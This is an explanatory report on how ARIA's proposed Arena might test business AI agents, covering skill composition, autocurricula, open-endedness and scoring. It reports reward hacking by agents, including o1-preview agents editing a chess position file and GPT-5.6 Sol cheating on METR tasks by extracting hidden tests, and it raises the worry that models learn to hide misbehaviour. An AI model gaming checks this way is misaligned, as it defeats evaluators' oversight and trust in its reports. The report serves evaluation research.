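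These findings don't really conflict. A short text can contain a weak metaphor and still pass because a slip in one skill doesn't ruin the next, whereas in multiplication one wrong digit spoils everything after it. Most of an agent's work in a business falls somewhere in between, since a clumsy sales letter may still work but a wrong bank account number won't.

All of these models are old by now, so the exact numbers say little about current agents. The methods have lasted better.

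### Can a model learn to combine skills?

Since 2025, researchers have mostly studied what kind of training makes a model combine things it has already learned. The answers depend a lot on the task.

In *OMEGA* (2025), Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models on separate mathematical skills. The models often solved more than 69% of the problems that needed only one skill, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two together. The exceptions were pairs of closely related skills.

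Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, suspected that models don't learn to combine skills because nothing in their training rewards them for it. To test this with skills that no model could have seen in training, they wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as `func_16`. One removes repeated letters, so "tiheass" becomes "tiheas". Another deletes vowels, so "tiheas" becomes "ths".

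Yuan and colleagues first taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, what each function does. They then hid the definitions and trained copies of the model in different ways on some of the functions, keeping the rest for testing.

One copy of the model practised single functions with reinforcement learning and got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it could combine functions without further loss, it should have solved about 81% of problems with two functions and 73% of those with three. It solved fewer than 25% of the two-function problems and close to none of the three-function ones. Accumulated errors on single functions can't explain a shortfall that large, so the model must have been failing to combine the functions.

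Another copy practised problems with two functions and was rewarded only for a correct final answer. On functions it had never seen combined, it solved 64% of the two-function problems. It solved about 30% of problems with three functions and 15% with four, though it had never practised any that long. A third copy practised the same two-function problems but learned by imitating its own correct solutions, a method called rejection fine-tuning. It solved only 15% of the two-function problems and at most 2.6% of those with three.

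The kinds of errors changed as well. Yuan and colleagues had another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort the answers to three-function problems. In the copies without successful practice at combining functions, more than half the answers ignored the combination and, for example, applied only one function. In the copy trained with reinforcement learning on two functions, this kind of error disappeared, and the most common error was a mistake within a single function. This copy still did worse on three functions than its results on two would suggest. Its 64% success rate with two functions corresponds to 80% per function, which would give 51% with three if every function were equally hard, but it got only about 30%. One reason may be that some of the functions make the string longer, which makes errors more likely in the next step.

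Reinforcement learning seems to have taught the model something new, rather than only making it more likely to give answers it could already have found with enough attempts. If training had only done the latter, the gap between the trained and untrained models should have shrunk when both got many attempts at each problem. It did shrink on easy problems, but on problems with five functions it grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

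The ability to combine skills also carried over to Countdown, a game in which the player has to reach a target number using a few given numbers and basic arithmetic. A model that knew the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of the three-number problems. After practice at combining string functions, it solved 35%, although it had never practised Countdown with reinforcement learning. A model that had learned to combine string functions but didn't know the basics of Countdown failed completely.

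Experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026) qualify this. Models practised chains of three to five arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Reinforcement learning helped a great deal if the model had already seen some two-part worked examples. Without them it didn't help at all, even though the model could do every part separately. The paper notes that this is in tension with Yuan's result. The difference may be because a model that almost never solves a chain of three problems almost never earns a reward, and so has little to learn from, whereas Yuan's model could start with two.

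The kind of combination seems to matter too. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a model practised writing small simulation programs, with separate exercises on topics such as gravity, moving boxes and rotating objects. Unlike the models in OMEGA, it could then write programs that combined these topics. The paper's explanation is that programs combine by joining finished modules, while a mathematical problem may need a new idea about how the parts fit together. On problems that needed a different type of solution, the model's success rate stayed near zero.

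*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) found differences even within Countdown. It represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. The models generalized to longer problems and to trees with unfamiliar shapes, but they learned balanced trees first and remained unreliable on some lopsided trees that were no deeper than ones they had mastered.

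He et al. compared the two kinds of training most directly. Their tasks involved data structures, such as the lists and trees in which programs keep information. They trained one copy of a model on single operations, such as inserting or deleting an item, and another on whole sequences of operations, for which it had to give the final state.

Training on single operations improved performance on those operations but did little for sequences that switched between inserting and deleting. When a task required merging the results of separate branches, the performance of the model copy trained on single operations soon fell to nearly zero as the problems got longer. Training on sequences improved performance on sequences and generally maintained or improved it on single operations. It helped only modestly with tasks that needed a skill the model hadn't been trained on.

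A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern. Models trained on requests needing one function call didn't become much better at requests needing several. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what a business agent does, though He and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Most of the models here are small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones do better before practice. *Composition-RL* (Xu et al., 2026) chained existing problems so that the answer to one supplied a value for the next. Four models, with 4 to 30 billion parameters, solved between 40% and 70% of chains of three without practice at chaining. After practice on chains of two, they solved between 69% and 80%. The smallest model gained 29 percentage points, while the 14-billion-parameter model gained only 10. So a capable model may need less help to combine what it knows, and the agents that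 enter the Arena will probably be far larger than any of these.

These studies show that it is risky to predict what an agent can do from tests of its separate skills. An agent may pass every test and still fail when it has to use two skills at once. Some practice at combining skills can also make it better at combinations it wasn't trained on. If such an agent does something surprising in a market, its trainer may have intended it to combine skills in general without planning that particular combination.

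### Measuring composition by depth

Several of these experiments train on short combinations and test on longer ones. Momennejad and Raileanu propose making this a standard measure, which they call compositional depth generalisation.

In this framework, an agent has a finite set *P* of primitives, small reusable operations such as retrieving a fact or comparing two distances. It also has a set *C* of ways to combine them, such as doing one after another, branching or repeating. The closure, written *L*(*P*, *C*), is everything the agent could reach by repeatedly combining the primitives in these ways. For example, starting from zero and repeatedly adding one generates all the natural numbers.

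An infinite closure is easy to get, as the example shows, and doesn't make an agent clever. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore look for the smallest set of primitives and rules that covers a useful range of tasks. To check whether an agent has learned the rules, they would draw each solution as a graph of primitives and test the agent on tasks whose graphs are deeper than any in its training (*d*(test) > *d*(train)). Yuan's experiment fits this description, with a training depth of two and test depths of three or more.

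The measure has two weaknesses for a test like ARIA's. First, it requires knowing how deep the training went, and for a commercial model only the trainer could know that, if anyone does. Second, it doesn't measure variety. An agent that inserts 30 items into a list one after another has gone deep without combining different skills, while one that combines programming with negotiation in two steps may have done something much more interesting. The test would need to report the number of different capabilities involved alongside the depth score.

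### A working definition

An agent, a group of agents or an agent with its machines has composed capabilities in an unplanned way if:

1. it reached a result by using two or more capabilities that an examiner can name and test separately
2. the result disappears, or becomes much rarer, when any one of those capabilities is missing
3. a named party, whether the trainer, the builder or the designer, did not specify or train that combination, as far as the available records show.

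The definition leaves out emergence, because a combination can be unplanned without any sudden gain in performance. It also doesn't require the result to be good. An agent that combines flattery with a payment tool to defraud a customer has still composed the two.

Some findings would count against a claim of composition. If an agent without the programming tool delays its orders just as often and earns just as much, programming didn't contribute to the result. If the harness contains an instruction to look for monthly discounts, the capabilities did combine, but the builder planned it. And if the agent delayed its order once in fifty runs, only because it forgot the order until the end of the month, the result was luck. An examiner would usually need the transcript and some reruns with one part removed to check for these problems.

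Success at the rate that *p*^n predicts is compatible with composition, and even suggests that the agent combines its skills without loss. But it counts against the further claim that a new ability has appeared, since the separate skills already account for the result.

A claim of composition is also weaker if the result depends on an accidental detail of the environment. Momennejad and Raileanu suggest that a capability that disappears after a small change was probably specific to the original setting. If the agent stops noticing the monthly discount when the supplier changes its name or starts quoting prices in euros, it may have learned a fact about one supplier rather than a way to combine programming with negotiation.

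## What do a vast strategy space and rival agents add to a test?

A shop that picks one of ten prices each day for thirty days has 10^30 possible price lists. A computer that checked a billion billion of them every second would need about 32,000 years to get through them all. A price list is also the simplest kind of plan, because an agent could write one on the first morning and then ignore everybody else.

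If a rival shop also picks one of ten prices a day, and each shop can see what the other has charged so far, the agent's plan must cover everything the rival might do. For the first day it needs only one price, so there are ten possibilities. For the second day it needs a price for each of the ten prices the rival may have charged on the first, which gives 10^10 possibilities. For the third day it needs a price for each of the 100 ways the rival's first two days may have gone, which gives 10^100. Multiplied together, these make 10^111 plans for three days of trading. For thirty days, the number of plans is 10 raised to a power written as thirty ones.

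The organisers can't list these plans. With a rival in the market, they also can't rank them without specifying the rival, because the profit from a plan depends on what the rival does. An agent that cuts its price every day may do well against a shop that never changes its prices and badly against one that matches every cut.

### Large spaces with easy answers

A good plan can still be easy to find. If the shop has no rival, and one day's price doesn't affect the next day's sales, the agent can choose each day's price separately. It then compares ten prices for each of the thirty days, 300 in all, instead of 10^30 lists of prices.

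*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a board game in which a single player places black stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround as much territory as possible. There are more than 10^108 ways to arrange the stones, but the solution is to put them along the edge, and a player who has noticed this has nothing more to learn from the game.

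Harder problems can have exploitable patterns too. Predicting how a protein folds is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. In its thesis, ARIA points out that the AI system AlphaFold 2 did so well because the proteins people care about form a narrow set with learnable regularities. ARIA also imagines an "AlphaStrategy" that would quickly find nearly optimal strategies for real-world games.

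Experts sometimes miss a good plan that is simple. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis et al., 2024) cites work on programs modelled on AlphaZero, which plays Go at a superhuman level. Researchers searched for ways to beat these programs and found some that even amateurs could learn.

A high profit in a vast strategy space isn't evidence of deep planning, because an agent might earn it with a simple tactic such as buying umbrellas in a dry month. The size of the space leaves room for plans that nobody wrote down and means the examiner has no answer key, but the test's difficulty depends much more on the structure of the market and on who else is in it.

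### How rivals set each other problems

The solitaire game turns into Go when a second player starts placing white stones on the same board. Black's problem now changes whenever White improves. Leibo and colleagues call this an autocurriculum. In machine learning, a curriculum is a series of tasks that a researcher arranges so that a system learns step by step. In an autocurriculum, the tasks arise without a researcher arranging them, because each agent creates new problems for the others as it adapts.

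Suppose an agent undercuts a rival by using a cheap, slow supplier. The rival loses customers and starts offering next-day delivery. The first agent then has to find a faster supplier or sell something that people don't mind waiting for. Both agents end up exploring new ways of doing business only because they want to earn more and their old ways have stopped working. Leibo and colleagues call this "exploration by exploitation".

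They hoped it might solve what they call the "problem problem". Researchers who want more capable agents have to keep building new environments for them, which is slow work, much like designing video games. In an unstructured challenge, the competitors would do some of that work for the organisers by making the test harder as they improve.

This can fail in several ways. The agents may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, or forget how to beat an old strategy, which then comes back. In a game with only a few strategies, the agents should approach a Nash equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and new problems stop appearing. Go is large enough that programs training against themselves kept discovering new ways to play. A vast strategy space and rivals therefore do more together than either does alone. Solitaire has a large space but no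 rival, and noughts and crosses has rivals but few strategies, so players of either game soon run out of new problems.

Leibo and colleagues suggest that people escaped the circles because human culture has an unusually long memory. The Arena might acquire a similar memory, since ARIA plans to ask contestants to publish their work after competing, including model weights and training data where relevant. Newcomers could then study past winners.

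### Six strategies for hide-and-seek

OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) is the classic demonstration of an autocurriculum. Simulated agents played hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in an area with walls, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

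After that, at every step, each hider received +1 if the whole team was out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them. The seekers received the opposite. There was also a penalty for straying too far from the play area, but no reward for touching a box or a ramp. The agents started with no idea how to play and learned by reinforcement. Six strategies appeared, one after another:

| Strategy | Games played by then |
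|---|---|
| Seekers chase, hiders run away | early in training |
| Hiders build forts out of boxes and walls, and lock them | about 25 million |
| Seekers use ramps to get over the walls | about 100 million |
| Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them before building | about 110 million |
| Seekers "surf" into the fort on top of a box | about 380 million |
| Hiders lock all the boxes they don't need | later still |

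Baker and colleagues expected no new strategies once the ramps were locked. They hadn't noticed that the simulated physics let an agent push itself along even when it wasn't touching the floor. If the agent was gripping the box beneath it, the box moved too. So a seeker would drag a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp, step onto the box, ride it to the fort and jump in. This required both climbing and gripping, capabilities that combined in a way the designer of the test hadn't planned. It also relied on a bug in the simulation and wouldn't work in a real room.

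In a variant of the game, the seekers earned points by eating food pellets, and the hiders lost the same number. During the preparation time, the hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner and walled them in with boxes. Two hiders pushed while the third followed at a distance, ready to fetch a box without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build one large fort around as much of the food as possible.

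Baker and colleagues tested how much of this came from the rivals and how much from their environment by making the environment less varied. Without walls, teams of one to three went through only four stages, and one hider against one seeker went through only two, with the hider using boxes as movable shields. With randomly placed walls, even one against one produced all six stages. So the same rivalry and reward led to very different amounts of invention, depending on what was in the environment.

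The training method also affected which strategies appeared. In the standard set-up, the part of the system that estimated how well a game was going had information about the whole scene, including things hidden from the agents. When Baker and colleagues removed that extra information and kept the same computing budget, the seekers learned to use ramps but the hiders never learned to defend against them. So an environment may still allow a strategy that doesn't appear in a test.

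The reward was a poor guide to these stages. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they learned to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. When one side's gain is the other's loss, both sides can improve a great deal while the score hardly changes. Baker and colleagues tracked the stages by measuring how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

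### Did the agents learn anything general?

A person who learned to build forts and climb into them would presumably learn something about building in general. Baker and colleagues used five new tasks in the same kind of world to test whether their agents had done so. They compared agents trained on hide-and-seek with agents that started from scratch and with agents that had previously been rewarded simply for reaching unfamiliar situations.

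The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both the explorers and the agents that started from scratch on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a hidden order, and placing boxes on marked spots. They did slightly worse than the explorers at remembering how many boxes had disappeared to each side. In the last task, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than the agents that started from scratch and ended up no better, even though they had already spent millions of games building shelters.

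Baker and colleagues also ran the five tasks on agents saved at each of the six stages. Agents from the last stage were 20% better than those from the first at returning to their starting point, so memory or navigation seems to have improved. But on the tasks that involved moving objects, agents from the first stage, which hadn't yet learned to use tools, did about as well as later ones. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the game for the agents to reuse them elsewhere.

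This is a warning for ARIA, which wants to know whether *general* capabilities emerge. The follow-up tests found much less transferable skill than the planning, teamwork and tool use in the final games suggested.

### More games and more agents

DeepMind tried to train more general agents by varying the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes XLand, a simulated 3D world in which software generates both the landscape and the rules. A goal might be to hold a purple sphere while standing near a yellow one, or to see the opponent without being seen. There are more than 10^16 landscapes of one modest size and more than 10^37 two-player games.

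Most of these tasks would have been too easy or too hard to learn from. The training software tested each proposed task on the agent and on a player that acted at random. It kept the task only if the agent rarely scored very highly but usually beat the random player, and the random player did badly. As the agents improved, the software gave them stronger opponents and more competitive games. The training ran through five generations, and each learned from the previous generation's best agent and also played against it.

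The final agent had trained on none of the test tasks, but it earned some reward in 95% of them, including every one that people could solve. This is a low bar, because some reward can mean a single moment of success in a two-minute game. But the agent could also play versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having practised either, which is better evidence of generality than anything in the OpenAI experiment. Rivals supplied only part of the variety, though, and much of it came from Stooke and colleagues and their software. The Arena will lack their filter for tasks that are too hard, so a weak agent there may meet only opponents that beat it easily, and learn nothing useful from them.

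Adding agents can also make a task harder. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) adapted a game in which players gather materials, make tools and fight through nine increasingly dangerous floors. They trained groups of different sizes with MAPPO, a widely used multi-agent reinforcement learning method. After a billion steps, every group earned less than 15% of the maximum reward, and larger groups earned less than smaller ones. One reason seems to be that all the agents shared the reward, which made it hard for each one to learn which of its own actions had helped. The gap between group sizes was smaller when each agent got its own reward, but agents in larger groups still collected less food, water and stone each.

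In a second version, Al Omari and colleagues gave three agents different roles and let them trade. The warrior, for example, can't make a stone sword unless the miner gives it stone. Agents trained with MAPPO learned to make this trade and traded more than agents trained with two other methods, but they earned the lowest total reward of the three methods. The agents were mostly supposed to help one another, so the results are weak evidence about rivals. They still show that an open-ended world with several agents doesn't reliably produce clever behaviour, and that better cooperation doesn't always improve a group's performance in the game.

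### Agents that don't train on the test

The biggest difference between all these experiments and the Arena is how the agents learn. The agents above learned by reinforcement over a huge number of games. As they played, software constantly adjusted their weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine its behaviour. At one minute per game, 380 million games of hide-and-seek would take more than 700 years. A language-model agent usually enters a challenge with fixed weights. ARIA allows teams to train their agents, but they can't do it by running a real shop millions of times.

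Such an agent can still adapt. Within a run, it can respond to the text in the model's context. It can also keep notes or build tools for later. Hughes and colleagues mention Voyager, an agent for the video game Minecraft that saved programs for skills it had checked and reused them in harder tasks, without changing the model's weights. Between seasons, the builders can read the transcripts, rewrite the harness or switch to a newer model.

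An autocurriculum in the Arena would therefore have far fewer rounds. ARIA's quarterly records of the best agents and red teams would give twelve snapshots in three years. But each round could bring a much bigger change. The hide-and-seek agents needed about 25 million games to discover forts, whereas a language model's training data already covers forts, haggling and invoice fraud.

Examiners will also find it harder to tell whether the agent or its builder made a discovery. If an agent starts checking its suppliers' references in the second season, its builder may have added an instruction after losing money in the first. To study the agent's own adaptation, an examiner would do better to compare the first and last weeks of a single run in which the builders couldn't intervene.

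### Measuring agents while changing them

ARIA wants the Arena to "surface and improve" the state of the art in secure coordination between agents. This means measuring what agents can do, then improving them through red teams, prizes and teams that copy what worked. These aims are compatible, but improving the agents this way makes the measurement harder. By the third season, the Arena's agents will be those that survived the first two seasons or copied the survivors, so they will no longer be a fair sample of agents in general.

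Suppose that red teams got agents to break their security rules in 30% of sessions in the first season and 30% in the third. It looks as though nothing has happened. But suppose the organisers had kept the old agents and the old red teams, and could run every pairing. They might find something like this (the numbers are invented):

| | First-season red teams | Third-season red teams |
|---|---|---|
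| First-season agents | 30% | 60% |
| Third-season agents | 10% | 30% |

Both sides have improved a lot in response to each other, but the flat score didn't show it. A falling score would be ambiguous too. The agents might have become more secure, or they might have learned to block only the tricks popular in the Arena. The careless teams might have left, or the best red teams might have found better-paid work.

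Rerunning old pairings would settle some of this. The baseline agent and baseline red team that ARIA plans to enter could serve as a fixed reference if ARIA keeps an unchanged copy of each. The organisers would also need attackers the contestants had never met, and tasks outside the contest like those Baker and colleagues used, to tell whether an agent is secure in general or just familiar with the Arena. ARIA may change the challenges each quarter, which should make it harder to win by memorising one, but also harder to compare seasons.

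If ARIA cared only about better tools, it could accept all this, since a tool that survives three seasons of attacks is probably worth having even if nobody knows exactly why it survived. There is less reason to trust that competition will favour security. In the hide-and-seek experiment it favoured whatever worked, including exploiting the bug, and in a market, hiding a breach may work as well as preventing it.

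### Is a challenge with one fixed reward open-ended?

ARIA uses "open-ended" loosely when describing its unstructured challenges. Hughes and colleagues define it more strictly. They consider a system that produces a sequence of things, such as designs, papers or strategies, and an observer who tries to predict them. The system is open-ended for that observer if the sequence is both novel and learnable.

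Let *ℓ*(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting item *T* after seeing the first *t* items. The sequence is novel if, for every *t* and every later item *T*, there is a still later item *T′* with a larger expected error, E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T′*)] > E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)]. An observer who stopped learning at any point would therefore always have harder items to predict ahead. The sequence is learnable if seeing more items always lowers the expected error on later ones, so that E[*ℓ*(*t′*, *T*)] < E[*ℓ*(*t*, *T*)] whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*.

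A television showing random noise isn't open-ended, because once the observer has worked out that it is noise, there is nothing more to discover. A television that keeps jumping to unrelated channels isn't open-ended either, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. A large strategy space is also not enough to make a test open-ended, as the solitaire example shows.

For the Arena, the sequence could be each season's winning strategies, and the observer could be an examiner who reads the transcripts. A system with a single fixed reward can still be open-ended. AlphaGo, a predecessor of AlphaZero, had only one goal, to win at Go, yet Hughes and colleagues count it as open-ended for human experts, because during training it kept finding moves that surprised them and they could improve by studying its play. It would never have surprised an observer who already knew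 the perfect strategy and cared only about how often AlphaGo could beat it. Nobody knows the perfect strategy for running a business, so the Arena's examiners are in the same position as the human experts.

Novelty ends when an agent can earn the full reward or has nothing left to try in its world. Hughes and colleagues note that a system built only to pass a Turing test needn't produce anything new once it has passed. Profit has no maximum, and rivals keep changing what it takes to earn it. But agents can still run out of new things to try. Baker and colleagues doubted that their agents would ever get beyond the six strategies. AdA, a later DeepMind agent trained on a successor to XLand with 25 billion task variants, began to run out of novelty after about a month of training. Hughes and colleagues call such a system finitely open-ended, and that is probably the most ARIA can hope for from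 a room with a limited number of machines, products and customers.

Organisers could test whether the surprises have continued so far, though no number of seasons could prove that they always will. They could give some experienced readers the transcripts of one season, others those of two and others those of three, and ask them all to predict how future winners will make their money. If the readers with more history do better, the sequence is learnable. If the readers with only one season do worse the further ahead they predict, the sequence is still novel. If nobody can follow the winning strategy even after reading the transcript, the challenge is no longer open-ended for its examiners, however inventive the agents have become.

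## What does a simple reward measure, and what does it miss?

Suppose the organisers of a business challenge awarded ten points for every successful negotiation. An agent that found a supplier with low fixed prices would score badly because it had nothing to negotiate, while one that haggled over every purchase would do well. The score would reward the organisers' own idea of good business. If they counted only profit, an agent could haggle as much or as little as it chose, and haggling would improve its score only if it raised profit.

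The main argument for a simple reward is that it specifies the outcome without prescribing how to reach it. It also makes unexpected behaviour easier to interpret. The hide-and-seek agents got no reward for touching boxes, so a reward for building can't explain their forts. With a single quantity, organisers can also compare a repair shop with a wholesaler without first deciding how many points a good repair is worth.

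The organisers learn little from a simple reward about how an agent got its result. One agent might earn £4,000 because it found a cheaper way to pack its goods, and another because it happened to stock umbrellas before a wet month. A third might earn the same amount by selling extended warranties and ignoring every claim. All three get the same score, though only the first agent's method is worth copying.

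Luck matters more as more agents compete. If 20 agents are equally skilled and their profits vary by chance, following a bell curve with a mean of £5,000 and a standard deviation of £1,000, the winner will earn nearly £6,900 on average. The winner will get the prize, and other teams may copy its harness, although it was no better than the agent that came last.

An agent can also improve its final figure by leaving problems for after the test ends. It could skip maintenance in the last week, or put off paying its bills until after the accounts close. Organisers can count unpaid bills as debts, but it is harder to put a figure on a worn-out machine or lost customers.

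### Goodhart's law and specification gaming

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them to steer the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

Profit can have the same problem. Among shops that mostly try to please their customers, the profitable ones are probably the well-run ones. But an agent that searches thousands of plans for anything that raises profit will also find plans that raise it without running the shop well, and a better search will find more of them.

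Specification gaming is behaviour that meets the letter of a goal but defeats its intent. In a classic example from 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, described an agent trained on the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but they earn points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% more than human players did on average.

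The boat example partly supports simple rewards, though people often cite it as a warning against them. Each item added to a score gives an agent another way to raise it without doing the job. The boat earned an intermediate reward for hitting targets, which usually happens on the way to finishing. A reward for finishing first would have been simpler and closer to what the researchers wanted.

Agents can also game a reward for the final outcome. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research told language-model agents to win against a strong chess engine and gave them access to the computer that ran the game. Some agents, including one based on OpenAI's o1-preview, edited the file that stored the position of the pieces. The instruction specified the outcome but did not require the agents to achieve it by playing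 chess.

This is awkward for an unstructured challenge, which is meant to reveal routes its designers didn't foresee, such as editing the chess file. Even with the transcript, reasonable people will sometimes disagree about whether an agent combined its abilities ingeniously or only found a loophole in the rules.

### One model, three time horizons

A case from June 2026 shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rules. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to measure the "50% time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. It doesn't measure how long the agent can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* points out. The test had over 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and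 a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same harness, and the result depended heavily on how it scored those attempts:

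| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | none published |

The same attempts can produce such different estimates because the success rate depends on how evaluators count cheating. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 12 hours, and it solves four honestly, fails three and cheats on three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 40%, which suggests a horizon below 12 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and if the evaluators discard those attempts, it is four out of seven, or 57%. Both of these rates suggest a horizon above 12 hours. The estimate can then rise sharply, because the suite has few longer tasks to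 limit it. For Sol, discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

The most useful figure depends on the question. The lowest is most useful to someone who wants to give Sol a job and get honest work back. But it may understate what Sol can do, since Sol might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting every cheat as a success surely overstates Sol's ability, because it assumes Sol would have solved all of those tasks. Discarding the attempts could also overstate it if Sol cheats mostly on tasks it can't do.

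The choice affects the ranking too. Transformer notes that at 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would be far ahead of both. METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. Based on Sol's scores on other benchmarks and the long-term trend, it judged that Sol was not much more capable than the best existing models.

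OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result. OpenAI's own documentation for Sol also supports the finding that the model cheats. It acknowledges cases of cheating and of fabricated research results, as Research & Development World reports.

METR at least specified what was off limits in its task descriptions. An autonomous business has far fewer such limits. For example, people could disagree about whether an agent that poses as a customer to learn a rival's costs is doing market research or committing fraud. METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of a task also influence how often a model cheats. So an agent told to "make as much profit as you can" might behave differently from the same agent told to "run an honest, profitable shop", even if the organisers score both on profit alone.

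### How ARIA proposes to score agents

ARIA wants to score each agent on both utility (completing the task) and security (respecting its security policies), rather than rely on a single number. It intends to plot the two scores on the same graph to find agents that are both useful and secure.

Agents need separate scores for security and utility because either score alone could favour a bad agent. An agent that never interacts with anyone leaks nothing, so its security is perfect, but it is useless. An agent that completes all sorts of tasks but gives away secrets in the process would still score well on utility, and ARIA considers most agents today to be like this.

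Cost efficiency, one of ARIA's secondary measures, can change which agent ranks higher. If one agent earns £120 and spends £45 on computing, while another earns £100 and spends £10, the second comes out ahead, with £90 to the first's £75. Measuring generalisation across challenges offers some protection against Goodhart's law, because a trick that exploits one market's rules is less likely to work in all the others.

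Red teams also have a simple reward. In the March proposals, they earn it only by making another agent break its security policy, not by completing tasks, so they can do business at a loss. A red team could offer a supplier three times the normal price for a shipment just to get its customer list, whereas a real thief would usually want to profit from the theft. In this respect, the Arena may be harsher than a real market.

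A red team could also game its reward by entering a weak agent under another name and then breaking it. ARIA's list of threats to the Arena includes using fake identities to distort the leaderboard, escaping the sandbox, stealing other contestants' code or strategies, and trying to overload the system. ARIA has asked for defences against all of these, so it has ruled out some tactics in advance even though the contest is open-ended.

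The tentative quarterly prize money of £250,000 comes to £50,000 per challenge if five are running. Over a year, the quarterly prizes would total £1 million, the same as the grand prize for a season. They are to continue "until we get to a good metric", which could mean until the scoring is right or until the agents do well enough. ARIA hasn't said how it would divide the money between ordinary agents and red teams, or how it would pick a single grand prize winner from a graph with two axes. It expects to refine the scoring with its partner, the contestants and the wider community.

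### What is a leak worth?

Imagine three agents that have each run a shop for a month:

| Agent | Profit | Data leaks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 0 |
| C | 90 | 0 |

If only profit counts, A wins, followed by B and C. If security counts too, one agent dominates another when it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. B dominates C because it earned more and was just as secure. Neither A nor B dominates the other, since A earned more and B leaked less. That leaves A and B undominated, and the graph doesn't determine which of them should get the prize.

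To choose between A, B and C, someone has to decide how many points to deduct for the leak. If the penalty is *p*, A scores 120 − *p*, while B and C still score 100 and 90. A wins if *p* is below 20, ties with B at 20, and loses to B above that. Above 30, A comes last. C always scores less than B, so the organisers can rule it out without agreeing on the penalty.

An agent D that never opens its shop would have a profit of 0 and no leaks. B and C both dominate it, so adding it doesn't change the result here. But if B and C hadn't entered, D would join A in the undominated set and win at any price above 120.

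The count of leaks may also be unfair to A. Suppose A made 200 deals that month and C made 20. One leak in 200 deals is a rate of 0.5%, and at that rate an agent has about a 90% chance of completing 20 deals without a leak. C may be no more careful than A and may simply have had fewer chances to leak. A security score would have to account for how many deals each agent made, and probably also for what it leaked, since leaking a customer's medical history is more serious than leaking last week's price list.

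A penalty also only works on leaks that somebody notices. If the organisers deduct 30 for a leak but catch only half of them, an agent like A can expect to lose 15 and finish on 105, ahead of B. The penalty would have to be more than 40 to remove that advantage. Red teams help because they are rewarded for demonstrating the weaknesses they find. An ordinary rival that has learned an agent's costs has a strong incentive not to report the leak.

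Penalties may also favour agents that are better at hiding their leaks. METR has a similar worry about cheating. It was somewhat reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see. It says it could become more concerned about a future model that showed much less misbehaviour, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Who sets the price?

ARIA keeps control of the choice of challenges and the programme's overall governance. It plans a Challenge Oversight Board, with members from universities, industry and civil society, to decide on rule changes. In its thesis, ARIA asks who would need to sit on the board for every competitor to trust it, especially with international teams taking part. The board's membership matters because raising the penalty for a leak from 15 to 25 would move the prize from A to B.

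The market could set the price instead. ARIA argues that security eventually becomes part of usefulness, because an insecure agent is less useful in the long run. If A's leak drives away customers worth 5 a week, its lead of 20 disappears after four weeks, and a longer test would put B ahead. But this works only if customers find out about the leak and the people harmed are ones whose business affects A's profit. If A leaks the home address of somebody who has never shopped there, its profit may not fall at all.

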